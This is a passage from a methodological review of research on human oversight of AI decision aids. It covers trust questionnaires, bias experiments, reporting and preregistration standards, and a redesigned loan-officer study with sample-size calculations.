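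The study also shows why researchers should observe choices as well as ask about them. Beforehand, 51% of the professionals said they preferred male applicants, yet those who chose without AI favoured women. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the choices as consistent with the stated preferences. That is hard to reconcile with these figures unless the people who preferred women felt more strongly. Individual professionals' stated preferences did predict their choices, equally well with and without AI.

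The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Joint Research Centre, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well. But it mainly compares people with an AI to people without one, which shows what happens when a company adds a biased adviser to a human decision. A company that already lets an AI decide would need a comparison with the AI's own choices to know whether adding a person would help. The professionals often ignored the generic AIs, which strongly favoured men, so they probably removed some of the bias against women that the AIs would have produced by themselves.

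The experiment also tested a basic form of oversight, in which the professionals had no training in supervising the AI, received no feedback on their choices and could not look for more information about an applicant. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. They also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, a priority that better information about the AI would not change.

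### A trust score in US defence testing

Wojton, Porter and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, wrote a questionnaire and presented it in *Initial Validation of the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST)* (2020). They intended it as a standard measure of trust in automated systems, for both military and civilian use, and as an aid to improving interface design.

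TOAST has nine items, which users rate from 1 to 7. Four cover how well users understand the system, including its capabilities and limitations. The other five are mostly about performance, such as whether the system works consistently and helps users achieve their goals. The team tested the questionnaire on one sample of people with military connections and another of civilians. In both samples, factor analysis produced two factors, understanding and performance, and scores on these factors predicted scores on measures of related constructs.

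This is better evidence than many trust questionnaires have, but the first factor measures perceived transparency and the second largely measures perceived trustworthiness, so neither quite measures trust. The item closest to trust is about whether users feel comfortable relying on the system's information. As in the loan study, people who merely feel better informed would get a higher overall score, so testers should report the two factors' scores separately.

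Two of the understanding items closely resemble the duty in Article 14 to ensure that overseers understand a system's "capacities and limitations". A provider might offer high scores on these items as proof of compliance, but an operator who has never seen the system fail may sincerely report understanding its limitations and be wrong. All nine items are also worded favourably, so a respondent who agreed carelessly would appear to understand the system well.

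TOAST is reasonable for its intended purpose. Soldiers who distrust a good system may switch it off, and testers would want to know that before an army buys thousands. A low understanding score could also be a sign to designers that the training or the interface needs work. The Joint Research Centre's method would be a poor way to learn either of these things, but TOAST could not have revealed that a biased AI changed whom people hired.

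### Whether oversight rules ask too much of people

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies can therefore do harm, by making faulty algorithms seem safe and letting agencies and vendors blame the person overseeing them.

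Green's argument relies on studies of behaviour rather than trust ratings. In Green's experiments with Yiling Chen, people who made predictions with an algorithm's help could not reliably judge how accurate the algorithm was, and did not adjust their reliance to its performance. Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

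Langer, Lazar and Baum are more hopeful. They treat oversight as a design problem that involves the technology, the choice and training of overseers, and their working conditions. Their paper proposes tests but reports none, so it cannot show that good design is enough. Buçinca's food experiment partly supports their view, because the kind of explanation affected how many errors people caught. It also partly supports Green, because people with the better explanation still missed more than a third of the errors.

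Gaudeul and colleagues take a position between the two. They want to keep human oversight, but they want organisations to stop relying on individuals and to monitor the results of decisions for bias, including decisions to override the AI. Such monitoring would catch a pattern that no single overseer could see. A manager who makes 12 reasonable-looking choices cannot tell from them whether the company is turning away women.

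None of these writers argues that a high trust score would show that oversight works. They disagree mainly about what should happen while evidence that it works is missing. Green would keep an agency from using an algorithm until it has that evidence, which could delay useful systems. The AI Act lets a provider sell a high-risk system that meets its requirements, and leaves much of the detail of proving this to standards still in draft. This could put people in charge of systems they cannot supervise.

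It is harder to establish how much research has shaped the rules. The Joint Research Centre's experiment cannot be the origin of Article 14, because the Commission proposed the article in 2021, two years before the experiment. Gaudeul and colleagues discussed their results with eight policymakers from across the Commission, who proposed ideas for new guidelines, training and monitoring. The study, which measured choices, therefore reached policymakers, but there is no documented effect on a rule yet.

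None of the works discussed here traces an oversight rule back to a trust or satisfaction questionnaire. To find such a link, a researcher would have to search a law's preparatory documents and the bibliographies of standards, then check whether the cited result affected the wording. The 2026 amendments justify relaxing the duty to train staff by citing stakeholders' experience and data on the burden for companies, but they cite no evidence on whether trained staff supervise AI better.

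## Standards for studies that inform oversight

An agency that wants evidence about human oversight has to decide which studies to rely on. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and AI evaluation have proposed rules that would have caught many of the faults in the earlier cases. Some would only require researchers to disclose what they did. Others would require them to check their measures, recruit enough people, or submit their plans for review before collecting data.

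### What authors should disclose

Flake and Fried propose six questions for authors to answer about every measure. The right-hand column of the table gives the answers for the invented loan study, in which 40 people rated ten statements about an AI adviser and the researchers concluded that explanations increase trust.

| Question | What authors should report | Honest answer for the loan study |
|---|---|---|
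| What is your construct? | Its definition and the theory behind it | Trust, the expectation of help under risk |
| Why and how did you select your measure? | Reasons for the choice and existing evidence of validity | We wrote our own |
| What measure did you use? | Source, version, wording, response options and how participants saw it | Ten statements, rated from 1 to 7 at the end |
| How did you quantify it? | Any recoding, the items in each score, the calculation and all analyses | The average of all ten ratings |
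| Did you modify the scale? | Each change, its reason, and whether it came before or after the data | No |
| Did you create a measure on the fly? | Why no existing scale would do, and any evidence of validity | Yes, and we have no such evidence |

The loan researchers could publish all these answers and still be wrong about trust. Flake and Fried acknowledge that full answers do not make a conclusion valid. But a reader who has the wording can see that two of the ten statements are about openness, and a reader who also has the data can leave those two out and find that the effect disappears.

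A scale's name does not identify which version a study used. Flake and Fried note that a well-known depression scale exists in versions with 6, 17, 21, 24 and 29 items, and Hoffman's satisfaction scale has versions with seven and eight. The timing of a change matters too, because researchers who drop an item after seeing the data may have done so for the result it gave. Researchers may also change a scale for weak reasons. Flake and Fried cite a review of 500 measures that found 18 cases in which researchers had merged two separate measures into one because of alpha, which can be high even when items measure unrelated things.

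### Checking the scale as well as describing it

In *Measurement practices in user experience (UX) research*, Perrig and colleagues (2024) ask for more than disclosure. They examined 60 papers from the 2019 to 2022 editions of CHI that used rating scales to study people's experience of technology. Trust was among the most frequently measured constructs, though only nine papers measured it. They then proposed six steps, most of which correspond to something they had counted in the papers.

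| Step | What the 60 papers did |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the research question needs a scale | Not counted |
| Define the construct | Measured 172 constructs, 114 of them in only one paper |
| Choose a scale that fits the definition | 12 gave reasons for every scale they used |
| Keep to the published version | 33 adapted at least one scale |
| Calculate indicators of quality | 22 reported any |
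| Report the whole process | 18 printed or shared all their items |

Researchers sometimes need to adapt a scale, but Perrig and colleagues say they should then check its quality again. Of the 33 papers that adapted a scale, 21 reported no quality check. Across all 60 papers, the most common check was Cronbach's alpha, which 20 reported. Four reported a confirmatory factor analysis and two reported an exploratory one.

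Only one of the 60 papers followed every practice the team looked for. The figure is low partly because a paper failed if it adapted a published scale, even for a good reason. Some researchers may also have done checks they did not report. But the team was lenient about the choice of scale, accepting any stated reason, however poor.

Deciding whether to use a scale at all is the step researchers can most easily overlook. Perrig and colleagues consider using no scale better than misusing one. For example, a designer who wants to know where nurses misread a chart should watch them read it.

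### Rules for the whole experiment

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes rules for questionnaires and for interpreting measured differences. Under these rules, researchers should interview people about how they understand the questions, test the full procedure on people outside the main study, and report what they changed as a result. The interfaces they compare should differ only in the feature under test. They should also define their participants by expertise and experience with AI, because readers can't tell from a term such as "users" whom the result applies to.

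The guidelines also distinguish four levels of transparency. Researchers can disclose what they did, share their data and materials, have an independent party verify them, or have others repeat the work. Repeating the work can mean rerunning the same analysis, trying other reasonable analyses on the same data, or collecting new data. A study can pass one of these tests and fail another. The guidelines cite a large project in which 74% of reanalyses supported the original conclusion but only 34% closely matched the original estimate. The US Army experiment on agent transparency would probably have done badly under other reasonable analyses, because its main result depended on whether the team reported one trust score or two.

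### Review before the data

A preregistration records a study's plan but does not ensure that anyone reads it. Flake and Fried cite a study of 89,204 registered studies, nearly a third of which changed their primary outcome after registration. Registrations can also be too vague to check. In clinical psychology, about one in three trial registrations lacked specific information about measurement. *RegCheck* (2026) introduces a tool that compares registrations with finished papers, and cites work suggesting that editors and reviewers do not check preregistrations.

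In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before data collection, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever it finds. Software engineers have begun to use a similar arrangement. *An instrument to measure factors that constitute the socio-technical context of testing* (2025) presents a questionnaire study whose design the researchers published before collecting data. According to the paper, feedback from early reviewers improves the methods and often comes with a commitment to publish.

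For studies of trust, the main advantage is timing. A reviewer who reads the loan researchers' plan can tell them to remove the two statements on openness while the change is still easy to make. Once the paper is finished, a reviewer can only reject it or ask them to rescore the data. CHI gives authors four weeks to revise, which CHI 2027's *Guide to a Successful Submission* warns is too short for another extensive evaluation.

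Some researchers worry that a fixed plan will stop them from learning from their data. Dix (2026), in *Not at CHI*, describes reporting standards as "a launch pad not a shackle". Dix co-wrote a proposal to preregister CHI experiments but resisted strict demands for preregistration, preferring to treat the plan as a starting point that researchers can depart from. The guidelines allow this if researchers report and justify each change. If they don't report a change, readers will mistake a discovery for a prediction.

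### What conferences require today

Much of the research on how people use AI appears at conferences, whose rules on research transparency remain mostly voluntary. CHI 2027's *Papers* page "strongly" encourages authors to share material that helps others reproduce their work, but heads its section on supplementary material "Optional". The guide for authors goes further, stating that quantitative studies should be reproducible and replicable and that reviewers "welcome and even expect" data, analysis code and questionnaires. Authors who can't share something should explain why. The guide describes the exact wording of questions only as "helpful". CHI 2027's *Guide to Reviewing Papers* tells reviewers to reward complete supplementary material and allows them to doubt a contribution if it isn't reported transparently. None of these documents calls for preregistration.

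Conference rules on transparency have become stricter. CHI's current emphasis dates from the community-led *Proposal for changes to the CHI reviewing guidelines* (2019), which the conference adopted from 2021. Under CHI 2026's *Papers Review Process*, organisers could reject a paper without full review if its transparency was "grossly insufficient". FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, goes further than CHI on preregistration. In its guide for 2027, ACM FAccT (2026) supports preregistration without requiring it, and asks authors who have preregistered to provide access.

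Encouragement alone has had limited success. *Revibing Code from Papers* (2026) cites studies in which only 2% to 3.5% of CHI authors shared their code. By contrast, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with both open code and open datasets at five AI conferences rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CHI, because AI researchers can often use a dataset that is already public, while a user study creates new data about people.

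Collins, who works on applying AI to financial decisions, has read hundreds of experimental papers for ideas. *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (Collins, 2025) reports that fewer than 10% of them had openly available data. When Collins emailed authors for data and materials, about 20% sent them within a day, while most never replied. These percentages come from papers that one practitioner chose to read, so they do not describe the field, but they show how hard it can be to check a result before building on it.

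Collins expects practitioners to filter out bad ideas by trying them and dropping what fails. That works for an interface that slows people down, because a company notices within days, but it works poorly for oversight. When a loan officer misses an adviser's mistake, the lender may not find out until the borrower stops paying, and even then may not connect the loss to the explanation on the screen.

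### A standard graded by the claim

The standard below is a new synthesis that none of these works proposes. It sets requirements according to what a study claims.

| Claim | Example | What the study needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Two of six loan officers misread the chart | Full disclosure of measures, participants, exclusions and analyses |
| General, about trust | Explanations raise loan officers' trust in the adviser | Also a validated or revalidated scale, one primary outcome and a planned sample |
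| Used to design oversight | Explanations help loan officers overrule the adviser when it is wrong | Also a behavioural outcome with known right answers, realistic overseers, correction for multiple tests and independent replication |

Most of the individual requirements have a published source. Flake and Fried ask for full disclosure, as do Simmons and colleagues. Perrig and colleagues ask researchers to choose validated scales and retest them after any change. The requirements for a single outcome, a planned sample and clearly defined participants come from *Principles and Guidelines*, which also includes replication in its highest level of transparency. The three levels in these standards are new, and so is the rule that ratings alone cannot support a claim about oversight, however good the scale. That rule follows from the food experiment, in which people caught fewer errors with the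 explanation they trusted more.

Exploratory studies have the lightest requirements because a designer can easily act on the findings and reverse the change if it fails. A general claim about trust needs a validated scale. Researchers who change a scale's wording can revalidate the scale by running a factor analysis and testing whether scores fall when the system gets worse. Few small teams have the resources to do that, so they have good reason to use a published scale unchanged.

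To support a claim about oversight, researchers should measure behaviour as the primary outcome, and any questionnaire they also rely on should be validated. Realistic overseers are people who would do the job of overseeing the AI, with the training, time and incentives they would have at work.

*Principles and Guidelines* argues against adopting only some of its rules, because they depend on one another and a strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. Showing a causal effect on a badly chosen measure, for instance, still gives "a credible answer to the wrong question". Under the graded standard, too, a large sample never compensates for a poor scale, and a study that misses a requirement has to make a smaller claim.

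A more serious worry is that the field may standardise too early. The trial guidelines call for their own expert review and piloting before anyone uses them to inform policy. A standard could also lock in a flawed instrument. If every study had to use the Jian scale, nobody would learn whether its second factor is distrust or an effect of wording. Perrig and colleagues suspect that researchers adapt old scales partly because the scales no longer fit current technology. The graded standard therefore specifies the evidence a scale needs without requiring a particular scale, so a better questionnaire could replace the Jian scale as soon as someone had tested it.

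### Redesigning the loan study

The original researchers concluded that lenders should provide explanations. Because this is advice on designing oversight, their study would need to meet the highest level. The study they ran meets only the exploratory level, and only if they disclose everything.

The redesigned study tests whether one-sentence explanations help loan officers tell the adviser's right recommendations from its wrong ones. Working loan officers replace the people who played the role. Each judges 50 past applications, and the adviser is wrong about ten of them, matching its usual error rate of 20%. Half the officers, chosen at random, see explanations. Researchers hold the sessions at the banks, where they can see who is answering. They run any attention check before random assignment.

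The researchers determine the right answers from whether applicants repaid their loans, which the bank knows only for applications it approved. They therefore either limit the study to approved applications, and say so, or have a panel of senior officers judge the rejected ones.

The primary outcome should also be chosen carefully, because an officer can score well on some measures by treating every recommendation the same way. Accepting them all would give an overall accuracy of 80%, and rejecting them all would catch every error. The researchers instead average the percentage of wrong recommendations that the officer overrules and the percentage of right ones that the officer accepts. On this measure, an officer who accepts everything or rejects everything scores 50%, the average of 0 and 100.

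### How many loan officers

The number of officers needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. The researchers follow the trial guidelines and plan for a *d* of 0.3. They then use the usual power calculation to find how many officers they need for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

| Situation | Officers per group |
|---|---|
| One test, perfectly consistent scores | 175 |
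| Six tests with Bonferroni's correction | 270 |
| One test, score reliability of 0.6 | 290 |
| Six tests, score reliability of 0.6 | 450 |

Low score reliability increases the required sample size because random error spreads the scores out, so the same difference amounts to fewer standard deviations. With a reliability of 0.6, a *d* of 0.3 shrinks to 0.3 × √0.6, or about 0.23. The required sample size is proportional to 1/*d*², so it rises from 175 to about 292 participants per group.

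If the bank compares four versions of the adviser in pairs, it will need six tests. With a reliability of 0.6, that would take 1,800 officers in total, compared with 580 for two versions. A team that cannot decide which two versions matter most should first run a small exploratory study to find out.

Suppose a pilot shows that scores based on 50 applications have a reliability of 0.6. The researchers can then choose between longer sessions and more officers. The following figures assume each application takes two minutes.

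| Applications per officer | Score reliability | Officers per group | Total hours of officers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.38 | 465 | 620 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 290 | 970 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 233 | 1,550 |

Short sessions use the least time overall but need the most people. Long sessions suit a study with few available officers, but tired officers may start to approve everything.

The obvious objection is cost. At €60 an hour, the middle option would cost about €58,000 in officers' time alone, many times the price of the original study. *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that some teams will find its demands hard to meet, and suggests lowering the cost with shared templates, training and sample-size calculators. The graded standard limits the expense to studies whose conclusions other people will use to design oversight. A bank that acts on a wrong conclusion could lose more than €58,000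 on bad loans. The Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending also showed that large samples of professionals are possible.

More funding can't produce a large enough sample when few experts exist. A country may have only a few hundred specialists who can read a particular kind of scan. Testing each person both with and without explanations reduces the number of people needed. It would cut the loan study from 580 officers to about 150, if each officer's two scores correlate at .5. But officers who have learned the adviser's weaknesses from its explanations may remember them in the session without explanations, which would hide part of the explanations' benefit. Several hospitals or banks can also run the same study and combine their data. If even that yields too few people, the researchers can interview the experts in depth and make an exploratory claim, since a small sample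 is weak evidence even when a larger one wasn't possible.

Finally, a separate team repeats the study at other banks. If explanations had no effect, the chance that both studies would find a significant benefit would be only 0.06% (0.025 × 0.025). This protects against false positives better than the guidelines' threshold of .005 for a single study, which would require about 490 officers per group. But the chance that both studies will detect a real benefit is only 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so readers should combine the two estimates instead of counting how many were significant. A regulator that must act before the replication is done can use the first study provisionally and set a date to review the decision.

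### The measurement statement

A paper on the redesigned study should describe its measures in enough detail to answer Flake and Fried's six questions. Here is an example of such a description, with invented results.

> Our primary outcome is appropriate reliance, defined as accepting the adviser's right recommendations and overruling its wrong ones. Each officer judged 50 past applications, including ten on which the adviser was wrong. The score is the average of the percentage of wrong recommendations overruled and the percentage of right recommendations accepted. We created this measure because many existing ones require a first decision without the adviser, which officers at these banks do not make. The score's reliability was 0.60 in a pilot with 80 other officers and 0.62 in this study. We have not tested whether it predicts performance at work. We also measured trust, defined as the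 expectation that the adviser will help an officer choose good loans when the outcome is uncertain and mistakes are costly. We chose the 12-item Jian scale because Scharowski and colleagues had tested it with AI, but they used videos of cars and chatbots, so their evidence may not extend to lending. Officers completed the scale in English, on screen, after the last application, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Before collecting data, we replaced "the system" with "the AI", as in the earlier test, and shuffled the items, because the original puts all the distrust items first. We averaged the seven trust items and the five distrust items separately and reversed none. Alpha was .92 and .87. A model with two correlated factors had a CFI of .95 and an RMSEA of .08, above the usual cutoff of .06, so we treat these results as tentative. We also wrote two items about the adviser's openness,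 which form a separate score for perceived transparency, and have no evidence of their validity. We dropped no items and calculated no other scores. Our preregistration names the primary outcome and the scoring rules, and our public repository contains all items, anonymised applications and answers, and the analysis code.

The statement takes up about 4% of an average-length CHI paper and discloses several weaknesses. The factor analysis is possible because the sample of 580 officers exceeds the 500 observations that the rule of thumb requires for this model.

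Authors could also produce such a statement without thinking about it. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue that checklists for documenting evaluations of AI models demand a lot of mental effort and make teams repeat one another's work, and note that this kind of documentation has not been widely adopted. They prefer a format that remains useful when some fields are empty and that software fills in from existing records where it can. User studies could also automate some of their documentation, because survey software already stores the wording, order and response options of every item and could export them with the data.

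A permissive format is less suitable for the reasoning. No software can tell whether two items about openness belong in a trust score, and readers can't judge this if the field for the construct's definition is empty. Reviewers can discourage thoughtless answers by checking one thing closely, such as whether each item fits the stated definition. CHI already has a suitable stage for this check. Under CHI 2027's *Papers Review Process*, a programme committee member reads an automated report on how well a paper's claims match its evidence before deciding whether the paper should go to full review. The report should flag mismatches such as a paper that measures trust but gives advice about oversight.

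### When the model changes before the study ends

Recruiting 580 officers, analysing their decisions and waiting for a replication could take two years, and by then the bank may have replaced the adviser. *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that AI changes faster than experiments can follow, and recommends fixing the model version during a study and reporting it. Outdated tests are also a concern in research without human participants. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a preregistered audit of academic AI evaluations, examines how far the tested models trail the newest ones, how often papers omit configuration details, and how often they make claims about a whole class of AI.

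The guidelines provide a template for stating a result with its limits. The loan study's result might read: "Among loan officers at three banks, one-sentence explanations from version 2.1 of the adviser raised appropriate reliance by 3 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 5.1), compared with recommendations alone, in a single session. Generalising to other versions, banks or longer use requires more evidence." A 3-point rise could mean that officers catch six more of every 100 errors without rejecting any more correct recommendations. A bank can weigh that against the cost of providing explanations.

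The existing results apply only to the adviser the bank used before version 3, so the researchers need to test the new version. They can keep the same officers, procedure and scoring rules, but they need to select new errors because version 3 will fail on different applications. If they repeat the study after each substantial change, they will learn whether explanations keep helping as the errors become rarer and harder to spot.
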